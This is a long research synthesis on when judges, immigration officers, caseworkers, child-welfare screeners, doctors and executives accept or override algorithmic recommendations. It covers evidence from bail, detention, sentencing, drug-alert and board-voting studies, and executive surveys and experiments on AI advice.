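The 50% and the 30–40% describe different groups, so the correction didn't change one into the other. The 50% is for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the 30–40% is for those near the high-risk cutoff, for whom the uncorrected figure was 40%. The two are easy to confuse because older accounts give 50% for people just below the cutoff. These include Albright's March 2024 abstract and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works.

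### Information or blame?

Albright considers two reasons why a recommendation might change a judge's decision. It might give the judge information about the defendant, or it might reduce the consequences the judge faces for a mistake.

In her model, judges get the blame when someone they release commits a crime or misses court, but not when they set bail that a harmless person can't pay. They may still regard detention as a cost. A judge in the model releases someone without money bail if:

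chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct ≤ chance that bail leads to detention × cost of detention

Suppose a judge considers being blamed for a released defendant's misconduct four times as bad as detaining someone, and 40% of defendants can't pay bail. For the judge, setting bail is then as bad as a 10% chance of blame, so the judge releases without bail anyone whose chance of misconduct is 10% or less. If a recommendation halves the blame, the limit rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct would now go free without bail, although the judge's opinion of that defendant hasn't changed.

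After Kentucky's law, judges became more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before. This is consistent with recommendations reducing the blame judges face. If recommendations mattered only because they revealed the risk level, the law should have changed nothing for judges who already knew it.

The clearest evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of 0. They had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates, so judges could easily see without a tool that they were low-risk. Release without money bail still rose from 66% to about 81% in this group, an increase that new information about the defendants' risk can't plausibly explain.

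This is good evidence that recommendations do more than reveal a risk level, but weaker evidence that they work by reducing blame. The requirement to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation began at the same time as the recommendations and applied to the same defendants, so neither comparison can separate the two effects. Albright argues that the requirement did not add much administrative work. But having to justify a habitual decision to another person, even briefly, may prompt a judge to reconsider it.

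Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because they took it as information about risk in general. A judge who didn't know how dangerous "moderate" was could have inferred from the law that it was safe enough. That inference can't explain much of the change for people with a score of 0, but it could explain some of the change near the cutoff.

In McKay's article, Albright suggests that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Albright is more cautious in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, referring only to "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would also cover the effort of giving a reason.

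If blame matters, judges should respond more to recommendations when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. This shows that public scrutiny affects bail decisions, but it may not make judges pay more attention to recommendations. A judge who became harsher before an election would also agree with more recommendations to detain.

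The recommendation did not help all defendants equally. In Albright's slides, which use slightly earlier estimates, 46% of white defendants and 37% of Black defendants got release without money bail after the law. If judges had followed every recommendation, the figures would have been 95% and 92%. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that the recommendation may protect judges from blame less in some counties than in others, but she did not measure blame directly.

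### Removing a recommendation to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people it wants to deport, made the opposite change. Its software could recommend detention, release, or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, the agency stopped the software from recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after that date and found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

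After the change, the software recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers overrode it only slightly more often than before. When they did override it, their supervisors were more likely than before to overrule them.

ICE also changed how the software scored the risk that someone would flee, so the fall in releases does not measure the effect of the label alone. Hausman could not tell how much each change contributed. The software also began to refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, some of whom might have chosen release. ICE was already detaining more people as a matter of policy. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) describes blanket detention of low-risk immigrants in the New York City area under the Trump administration. A gradual shift in policy would not explain a sudden drop in June, but any new instructions officers received with the software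 might.

Hausman's results may apply more to employees than to judges, because ICE officers answer to supervisors while judges are independent. Before the change, officers rejected recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never rejected recommendations to detain. That deference to detention recommendations seems to have lasted. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people whom the software recommended detaining, according to a government audit reported by HSToday, a homeland security news site. In a sample of those releases, auditors found that 71% lacked a sufficient justification, so strict enforcement of the paperwork was probably not what kept officers from releasing more people.

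### Recommendations with mistakes in them

*Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) used arithmetic errors to test whether a recommendation itself affects the sentence. In Maryland, officials calculate the recommended sentence on a worksheet, and about 10% of the recommendations contained a mistake. If a worksheet should recommend two to four years but an error makes it three to five, the offender and the crime haven't changed, so a longer sentence suggests that the judge was following the number.

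Judges responded to incorrect recommendations, but not for every kind of crime. Bushway and colleagues found no sign of a direct effect for property offences, which judges see often, and a larger effect for crimes that were rarer and more complicated to sentence. They conclude that recommendations have less influence when the court has more experience.

A need for information seems to explain this pattern better than a fear of blame does. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of burglars has a good idea of the usual sentence, while a judge with an unusual case may have little to go on besides the recommendation. Blame could still play a part, since an unusual crime may attract more attention. The journal version of *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012) reports that errors were also more common for rarer offences and on worksheets completed by less experienced staff. Cases with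 errors may therefore have differed from the rest in other ways.

The effect on time in prison was probably small because parole boards seem to have offset much of the guidelines' influence. A recommendation can apparently change one official's decision without changing the final outcome much.

### When going against advice makes a mistake worse

The judges in Albright's study face less blame when they follow a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess model the reverse, in which a mistake carries a larger penalty if the person made it against advice. In the earlier example of a merchant deciding whether to stock a new product, the added penalty led the merchant to reject a product that seemed worth the risk.

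The extra penalty for wrongly rejecting a recommendation may come from an audit or a public backlash, but it may also come from regret. McLaughlin and Spiess also draw on research showing that people feel losses from a reference point more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation becomes that reference point, a doctor who wrongly rejects it may regret the decision more, even if nobody else finds out.

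In either case, the doctor follows the recommendation too often and makes too little use of information the software lacks, such as how the patient looked in person. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people are reluctant to reject a cautious recommendation, the software should give it less often. It could also display "don't know" when its prediction is least certain, leaving the doctor to use their own judgment. This assumes that designers know roughly how much people fear going against advice, which would be hard to measure.

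Fear of public blame for rejecting a recommendation is a poor explanation for what happened in Kentucky, because a judge who ignores a recommendation to release and sets unaffordable bail will rarely be caught in a mistake. A better explanation is that the recommendation protects judges who follow it from blame. Fear of extra blame for rejecting a recommendation is more plausible when the recommendation is to detain.

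Concern for reputation can also make people override more. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) models a company where skilled workers forecast better than the software and unskilled workers forecast worse. The company would get the best forecasts if only skilled workers overrode the software. But then every override would be a sign of skill, so unskilled workers would override it too, to impress their boss. In the model, unskilled workers always make at least some overrides, even though this makes their forecasts worse.

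Weitzner's theory and the blame theories can both be right, because different jobs create different incentives. A judge whom voters notice mainly after a disaster has a reason to follow the recommendation to avoid blame, while an analyst may need to disagree with the software to show that they add something to it.

### A prediction can create blame too

Between October 2013 and February 2014, job centres in the Swiss canton of Fribourg tested software that predicted how long each new job seeker would be unemployed. The software was meant to help caseworkers spot people who might be out of work for a long time and give them more support, but it made no recommendation. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses the experiment, which covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. Each caseworker gave their own estimate, then saw the software's prediction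 for a random half of their cases.

Seeing the software's predictions led caseworkers to put more effort into helping the wrong people. When the software predicted 90 days of unemployment or less, caseworkers who saw the prediction were about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within 30 days. The increase was about 13 points when the caseworker had also expected a short spell. People predicted to have long spells got no more meetings than before.

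Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. Supervisors monitored how quickly people found work, but they could not easily tell whether a long spell of unemployment was the caseworker's fault or just a difficult case. The prediction gave supervisors a standard to judge by. A caseworker would have to explain why someone was still unemployed after six months if the prediction had been 60 days, but not if it had been a year.

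When caseworkers did not see a prediction, they did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases because they produce quick successes. The software's predictions were also very poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. The predictions therefore gave caseworkers almost no information about who would find work, though the caseworkers may not have known that.

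The blame explanation is only an inference, because Arni and Körtner did not observe supervisors blaming anyone. Caseworkers may instead have believed that an early meeting would be most useful to someone who was nearly ready to start work. They would have been at least partly right. Among people with short predictions, the share who found a job within three months was about 7 percentage points higher when the caseworker saw the prediction, with no sign that the jobs paid less. Meetings were the only measure of caseworkers' behaviour that clearly changed; the other three were job-search requirements, sanctions and places on employment programmes.

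A recommendation may have protected judges in Kentucky from blame for a bad outcome, while a prediction seems to have exposed caseworkers in Fribourg to blame. An agency that shows staff only a prediction, to leave the decision to them, may therefore still change what they do in ways it didn't intend.

### Why judges can reject most recommendations and still be influenced

If judges seldom choose an option, recommending it can make them choose it more often even though they still usually reject it. Kentucky's reform made release without money bail about 50% more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, but only raised the rate to about 46%, so judges still rejected more than half of the recommendations.

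The contrast is sharper near the high-risk cutoff. Among people with a score of 13, release without money bail rose from 18% to about 28%, so judges rejected roughly seven recommendations in ten. The recommendation itself accounts for about 5 or 6 points of that 28%, which is a large effect relative to the low starting point but changed the decision for only about one person in 20.

The same explanation can account for ICE's experience. Suppose the software recommends release for 20 of 100 people. Officers release 8 of those 20 and 2 of the other 80, so they reject 60% of the recommendations to release. If officers would have released only 3 of the 20 without the recommendation, removing it cuts total releases from 10 to 5. These numbers are invented, but they match both the halving that Hausman found and the fact that officers rejected most recommendations to release.

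Albright measured whether judges required money for release, not whether defendants got out of jail, so her result is compatible with the small change in incarceration that Stevenson and Doleac described in their brief for the American Constitution Society. Her data end in mid-2013, so they can't show whether the label effect later faded, as the wider increase in release without bail did.

Blame may help explain why judges respond to recommendations yet still reject them so often. A recommendation to release may reduce a judge's blame for a later crime, but it doesn't remove it. A judge who thought the decision was close may therefore choose release, while one who was seriously worried about the defendant will still set bail. A recommendation to detain adds to the pressure officials already feel to be cautious, which may be why ICE officers almost never rejected one.

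## Do overrides make decisions better or worse?

Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 62% of the wrong ones and 2% of the sound ones. A careless reviewer rejects 5% of each. Both override 5% of the recommendations, but the careful reviewer catches about six of the 10 errors, while the careless one catches an average of 0.5.

| Average per batch of 200 | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
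|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Sound recommendations rejected (of 190) | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| All overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Bad decisions after review | 7.6 | 19 |

The last row adds the errors each reviewer missed to the sound recommendations they rejected, assuming that rejecting sound advice leads to a bad decision. Without a reviewer there would have been 10 bad decisions, so the careless reviewer nearly doubles the number.

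In general:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones rejected) + (share that are sound × share of sound ones rejected)

The careful reviewer's override rate is 0.05 × 0.62 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.05, but many other combinations give the same result, so an override rate can't measure oversight. Measuring oversight requires finding out which recommendations were wrong and counting rejections of wrong and sound recommendations separately.

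Park and colleagues studied 382 drug alerts in their Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records and judged 28 of the alerts relevant. Doctors overrode 15 of those 28 (54%) and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones (96%), for an overall override rate of 92.9%.

The reviewers considered 92% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 93% of the time. The doctors did distinguish somewhat between alerts, heeding nearly half of the relevant ones and very few of the others. The sample isn't typical, because Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode and left out drug interactions. The reviewers' independent verdicts on the doctors' responses also agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance.

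### Bail judges against the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's risk tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

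These rates measure whether the defendant got out, not what the judge ordered. Defendants who paid bail count as released, and those who couldn't pay count as detained. A judge who set bail at slightly more than the defendant could pay could therefore override a recommendation to release without meaning to.

A judge who accepts the tool's predictions may still override it because she wants to release more people, or fewer. Only disagreement about who is riskiest tests her predictions against the tool's, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

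effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number

Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again before trial. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks people exactly as the tool does would release the same 80, and the difference in misconduct would be zero no matter how often she overrode the tool's recommendations.

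Some of those 80 people stayed in jail, so the selective labels problem from Dane County arises here too. To address it, Angelova and colleagues used the court's shift system, which assigns cases to judges more or less by chance, so judges on the same kind of shift see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show how almost all such people behave when free. For each score, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

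Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues reaches the same conclusion and gives the same two figures in its abstract.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 97%, and it depends on how one treats money bail, which the tool never recommends. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only people released without money bail. Nearly all judges still did worse than the algorithm, but only 8% did worse than chance. Many judges may have been worse at guessing who could afford bail than at identifying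 risky defendants.

The law in this city tells judges to consider only misconduct when they decide on release. Some judges may still have had other aims, but most also did worse than the algorithm within groups of defendants of the same race, age or severity of charge. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues looked only at missed court dates, only at new arrests or only at violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

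### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override the algorithm significantly more or less often than the others. They also released similar shares of people at each risk score. A court administrator could not have identified them from override rates alone.

Years of experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no clear difference either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (a correlation of 0.64), so the differences between judges weren't just luck. Judges counted as "better" if the estimated chance that they did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group probably includes some who did worse.

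Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the better judges' decisions and another to imitate the weaker judges', using the facts that the risk tool uses. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in how they used private information, meaning facts that the judge has and the tool lacks.

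Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. They also reacted to events irrelevant to the case before them. In the four shifts after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

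In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford.

I am slightly cautious about calling all of this predictive skill. The better judges were also 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' success came from the conditions they set rather than from their choice of whom to release.

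### Correcting a faulty score

Workers on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate, or "screen in". Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval to reject it.

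For part of the tool's first years, a fault fed some wrong inputs into the calculation, often a zero where the family had a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the software should have displayed. The fault was usually mild, but it gave researchers a set of real cases in which professionals received bad advice, which would be hard to arrange on purpose.

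Workers were best at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those where the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgment, as the county opened a case for the family in more than half of the screened-in referrals with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other screened-in referrals in that range.

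They were less good at rejecting false alarms. Workers screened in 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those where the label was an error, so they rejected 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat fewer than 34% of the right ones. They could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, but they still followed most of the wrong ones, perhaps partly because rejecting a label meant going to a supervisor.

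Workers changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, so this pattern can't be explained just by their ignoring the score and reading the files as they had before. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%. Oddly, that share was about the same whether the displayed score was right or far too low. The tool may have made workers look harder at a family's records in general, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this.

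"Wrong" in this study means only that the displayed score differed from the one working software would have produced. Workers could look up the correct records, so they could catch a faulty input without being better than the tool at predicting harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions without a score. People hired later might be less able to tell when a score is wrong.

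### Overrides and racial disparities

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the same hotline to examine what would have happened if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk. The table shows the share of children who were, or would have been, screened in. The last row, for a stricter rule, comes from the paper's counts of children in each risk category.

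| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, all high-risk cases | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's disparities by about 11 points. This is true compared with letting the tool decide alone, but the gap was about the same before the tool was introduced. The workers' overrides therefore seem mainly to have kept the tool from widening the gap.

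The size of the reduction also depends on the rule. Investigating every high-risk case would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children, compared with the workers' 47%, so the 17.9-point gap is partly due to investigating more families. But the stricter rule would have investigated far fewer families than the workers did and still produced a larger gap than theirs, so the choice of threshold probably doesn't fully explain the workers' smaller gap.

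*Better Together* (2025) provides stronger evidence about how workers perform with a tool. It reports a child-protection trial that randomly assigned, for each family, whether workers could see the tool's output. Access to the tool reduced both harm to children and racial disparities, and workers' discussions shifted towards matters the tool did not cover. The trial compared workers with and without the tool, so it can't show whether workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

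In courts, the pattern is often the reverse. Riley cites research in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants and disadvantaged Black and Latino ones. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. These judges also tended to do better on misconduct, which is some evidence that the others were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

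### Were doctors right to override drug alerts?

Many studies ask pharmacists or doctors to go through patients' records and decide whether an override was appropriate. An override usually passes if the doctor's reason fits the guidelines and the chart, such as a promise to monitor a patient whose condition allows it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* sets the verdicts from Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study beside those from a second study of theirs, in a teaching hospital. Both used data from between 2009 and 2012:

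| Type of alert | Outpatient: overridden | Of those, appropriate | Hospital: overridden | Of those, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 82% | 97% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 52% | 98% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 68% | 62% |

Doctors in the outpatient practices overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and disapproved of 88% of the interaction overrides. The doctors overrode 60% of the interaction alerts they saw, so if the reviewers were right, the doctors wrongly dismissed about half of those alerts.

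Other panels reached very different conclusions. In two studies of intensive-care units that used records from 2016, reviewers judged overrides of interaction alerts very differently, approving of none in one study and 82% in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the difference probably comes from the standards each panel adopted or the alerts it examined. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the more recent study of two Saudi hospitals, found that doctors most often overrode alerts inappropriately when the alerts concerned allergies, the opposite of what Nanji and colleagues found. The Saudi study assessed only 307 of more than 4.4 million alerts.

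Patient harm is a better test than a panel's opinion, but only 5 of the 23 studies in the review measured it. All five reported more harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides. So at least some of the overrides that reviewers criticised harmed patients, even if most overrides were harmless.

### Why the verdicts differ

Overrides look better when the tool is worse. In Seoul, 93% of the alerts were irrelevant, so even a doctor who dismissed alerts at random would usually have been right. In the example at the start, 95% of recommendations were sound, so rejecting them at random mostly did harm. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant to make hospital staff check a patient's home medications on admission. It also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. Overriding it there takes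 no skill, and a high rate of appropriate overrides would be evidence of bad software more than of good clinical judgment.

Alert fatigue may explain why doctors in Seoul overrode the 15 relevant alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) links this fatigue to false alarms that make overriding a habit, but the 15 overrides don't establish that habit was the cause.

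It is harder to say when a forecast is wrong. In the mid-Atlantic city, roughly 29% of defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain missed court or were arrested again, compared with about 14% of those released as recommended. Most of the overrides therefore turned out well, in that the defendant came to court and was not arrested again. But the tool had correctly identified a riskier group, and an official who considers a 29% risk too high would still call those releases mistakes. For this reason, Angelova and colleagues compared whole groups of released defendants instead of scoring each override.

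Access to useful private information may explain much of the difference between the bail judges and the hotline workers. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, without first speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. Hotline workers heard the call and could check the family's records. In Dane County, where the judge heard from both lawyers, following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than his own decisions did. But extra information isn't enough by itself. Recruiters could interview applicants, and those who made more exceptions to the test's ratings still hired people who left their jobs sooner.

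Reducing overrides wouldn't necessarily help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports little change in misconduct rates when judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain.

Whether overrides improve decisions also depends on which outcomes are counted. RAND found that stricter judges detained more people without reducing reoffending, which makes their overrides look bad only if needless detention counts as a harm. In child welfare, the tool predicts events such as foster placement, while a worker may care more about whether the child is safe today. Investigating a family can also lead to the placement that the tool predicted. Stapleton and colleagues therefore object to judging workers only by how well they anticipate the outcomes the tool is designed to predict.

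Even on those outcomes, Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about whether the tool alone or workers using it are more accurate. In their original analysis, the tool was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data and the researchers changed which cases to include, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers.

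## What do these records predict about executives facing AI recommendations?

No company appears to have published a log of how often its executives accept or override AI recommendations. Deloitte advises companies to keep "logs of all human-AI disagreements", so some may already have the data. For now, predictions about executives must rely on surveys, a few experiments, and comparisons with professionals whose decisions have been recorded.

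The closest thing to a published acceptance rate comes from General Atlantic, an American investment firm that has added a non-voting AI system called Ada to its five-person investment committee. The firm's chief executive, Bill Ford, says in Axios' *AI "might be the biggest" tech cycle of his career* (2025) that Ada has disagreed with the human members before. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) puts the agreement at 80–90%. This is not an acceptance rate, because neither source reports whether the committee decides before or after hearing from Ada. Ada also works from 45 years of the firm's own investment memos and results, so frequent agreement is unsurprising.

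Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent director. *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as attending six of seven board meetings after its election in September 2025. The report's pages on the board don't include a count of SKAI's votes or of how often the human directors voted the other way.

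### What executives say in surveys

Four recent surveys asked executives how they respond to AI. Capgemini Research Institute, part of a consulting company, ran one. Software companies ran or commissioned the other three: Confluent's British survey, reported in Milburn's *The AI influence* (2026); Dataiku's survey with the pollster Harris Poll; and a survey for SAS, covered in Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026).

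| Survey | Who answered | What they said | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini Research Institute | 500 top executives at organisations with revenue above $10 billion, August–September 2025 | When AI contradicts them, 1% follow it and 16% override it | Consulting, including on AI |
| Confluent, in Milburn | 200 top executives in the UK | 70% question their own judgement when it conflicts with AI | Data-streaming software |
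| Dataiku and Harris Poll | 900 chief executives worldwide | 4% never ask for AI recommendations to be justified | AI software |
| SAS, in Semafor | 2,700 "decision-makers" in 28 countries | Their top reason for overriding AI is a poor explanation | Analytics and AI software |

The surveys give different estimates of how much executives use AI. In Confluent's survey, 62% said they rely on it for most of their business decisions. In Capgemini Research Institute's, 17% said they actively use it in strategic decisions and another 42% said they use it selectively. Some of the gap comes from the questions, because Confluent's was about business decisions in general and Capgemini's was only about major choices, such as acquisitions or entering a new market.

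The two surveys also seem to disagree about whether executives defer to AI when it contradicts them. Only 1% of executives in the Capgemini Research Institute's survey follow the AI, yet 70% of those in Confluent's doubt themselves. Both findings could be true, since people can question their own judgement and still stick to it.

The 1% who follow the AI also doesn't settle how often executives end up doing what it recommends. Another 16% override it, but 39% said they explain their reasoning to the AI and work towards a better decision with it, 27% talk to their team, and 17% have the AI redo the analysis. These last three groups didn't report their final decisions, so the share who end up following the AI's first recommendation could be anywhere from 1% to 84%. The question also covers only cases where the executive and the AI already disagree, so, like a count of drug alerts, it leaves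 out cases where they agreed from the start.

Dataiku's 4% figure doesn't establish the "near-universal scrutiny" that Dataiku infers from it, because the other 96% includes anyone who asked for a justification last year, whether once or every time. A more useful result is that 34% of these chief executives work under an arrangement in which AI recommends and humans approve.

Surveys of trust are equally mixed. According to the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*, a study by the software company SAP found that about 74% of executives have more confidence in AI's business advice than in that of colleagues or friends. Capgemini Research Institute found that only 48% of executives had above-average trust in AI, and that chief executives were among the least trusting. Dataiku reports that the share of chief executives who think an AI agent could advise them at least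 as well as a board member fell from 94% in 2025 to 83% in 2026. Even 83% may be weak evidence of trust in AI. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, describes a poll with the same 94% result as asking about "at least one" of their board members, and most chief executives probably have at least one board member whose advice they don't rate highly.

The sponsors' interests are visible in some of the survey questions. Confluent sells software that supplies companies with up-to-the-minute data, and it chose to ask respondents whether they would feel more confident in AI that used such data. The 91% who said they would may have been sincere.

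People can misreport their own behavior even when they answer honestly. Judges said they relied on risk scores more than court records suggest they did. Executives could likewise overstate their use of AI to seem modern or understate it to seem in charge. SAS's respondents may also blame an override on the AI's poor explanation rather than admit they preferred their own idea.

### How boards voted before AI

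Executives and directors were approving other people's recommendations long before AI made any. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a year of minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes, from 2007 to 2009, cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and include what each person said.

Boards voted against the chief executive's proposal in 0.9% of decisions and only partly agreed with it in another 1.5%. The combined rate was 1% on business matters and 4.5% on staff and benefits. (The working paper's abstract gives 3.3% for overall disagreement, but in the text that is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The abstract of the 2013 journal version gives 2.5%.) In 99% of cases, the board had only one option to consider.

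In 63% of meetings, these directors asked for more information, took an initiative of their own, or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Much of their disagreement never reached a vote. At two of the companies, the board thought the proposed budget was much too large. One board demanded cuts and did not approve the original. At the other, the chief executive said he regarded this interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget, which would appear in a log as acceptance.

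Some of the largest decisions did not come to a vote either. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive kept the board informed about negotiations for a replacement, chose the new partner himself and then told the directors. They approved only the legal papers, two meetings later.

The companies were unusual because ministers appointed their directors, who earned $185 to $350 per meeting. The minutes also leave out anything said in corridors or over the phone. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point to interview studies of large American companies that describe the same reluctance to confront the chief executive.

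A board that approves 97% of an AI system's proposals would therefore be deferring to it about as much as these boards deferred to their chief executives. But directors can dismiss a chief executive whose proposals keep failing, and at least two of the four chief executives who left these companies during the study left under pressure from the board. It may be less clear who should answer for an AI system's run of bad proposals.

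AI could also weaken the board's check on executives. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can get private advice from AI, and so needs the board's advice less and has less reason to share information with directors. In the model, companies respond by making their boards less independent to encourage sharing, and chief executives become harder to remove. This theory has no data behind it yet, but it is consistent with Confluent's finding that 65% of executives make fewer decisions collaboratively since they started using AI.

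### Experiments with AI advice

In one experiment, executives changed their minds after consulting AI. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes how nearly 300 managers and executives saw Nvidia's recent share prices and forecast the price a month ahead. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Discussion with peers made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues think ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers made people too confident.

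The experiment is a warning about overconfidence, but it doesn't measure how often executives accept AI recommendations, because ChatGPT answered their questions without recommending a particular forecast. It also used only one share, Nvidia, which the researchers picked because its price had risen so sharply (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Whether optimism about such a share is a mistake depends heavily on what its price does next.

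Experiments with ordinary employees and investors come closer to measuring acceptance. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, saw an aggressive or conservative AI recommendation, and could revise their choice. Of the 400, 81% revised it, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, which is about 77% of all participants. The revisions changed how risky their portfolios were but did not improve the return for the risk taken.

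Most of them mixed the advice with their own first choice instead of adopting it. A study that counted only exact matches as following the advice, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did at Zara, could have classified many of them as overriding the AI. The same problem will arise with executives, who can, for example, approve a budget at 90% of the recommended size. The pension choices were also hypothetical, and people may be more willing to follow advice when they have no money at stake.

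AI can also persuade people to make plainly bad choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered participants two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund were less persuasive. Unlike these participants, executives have staff who can check a recommendation, but few business decisions contain a mistake this easy to find.

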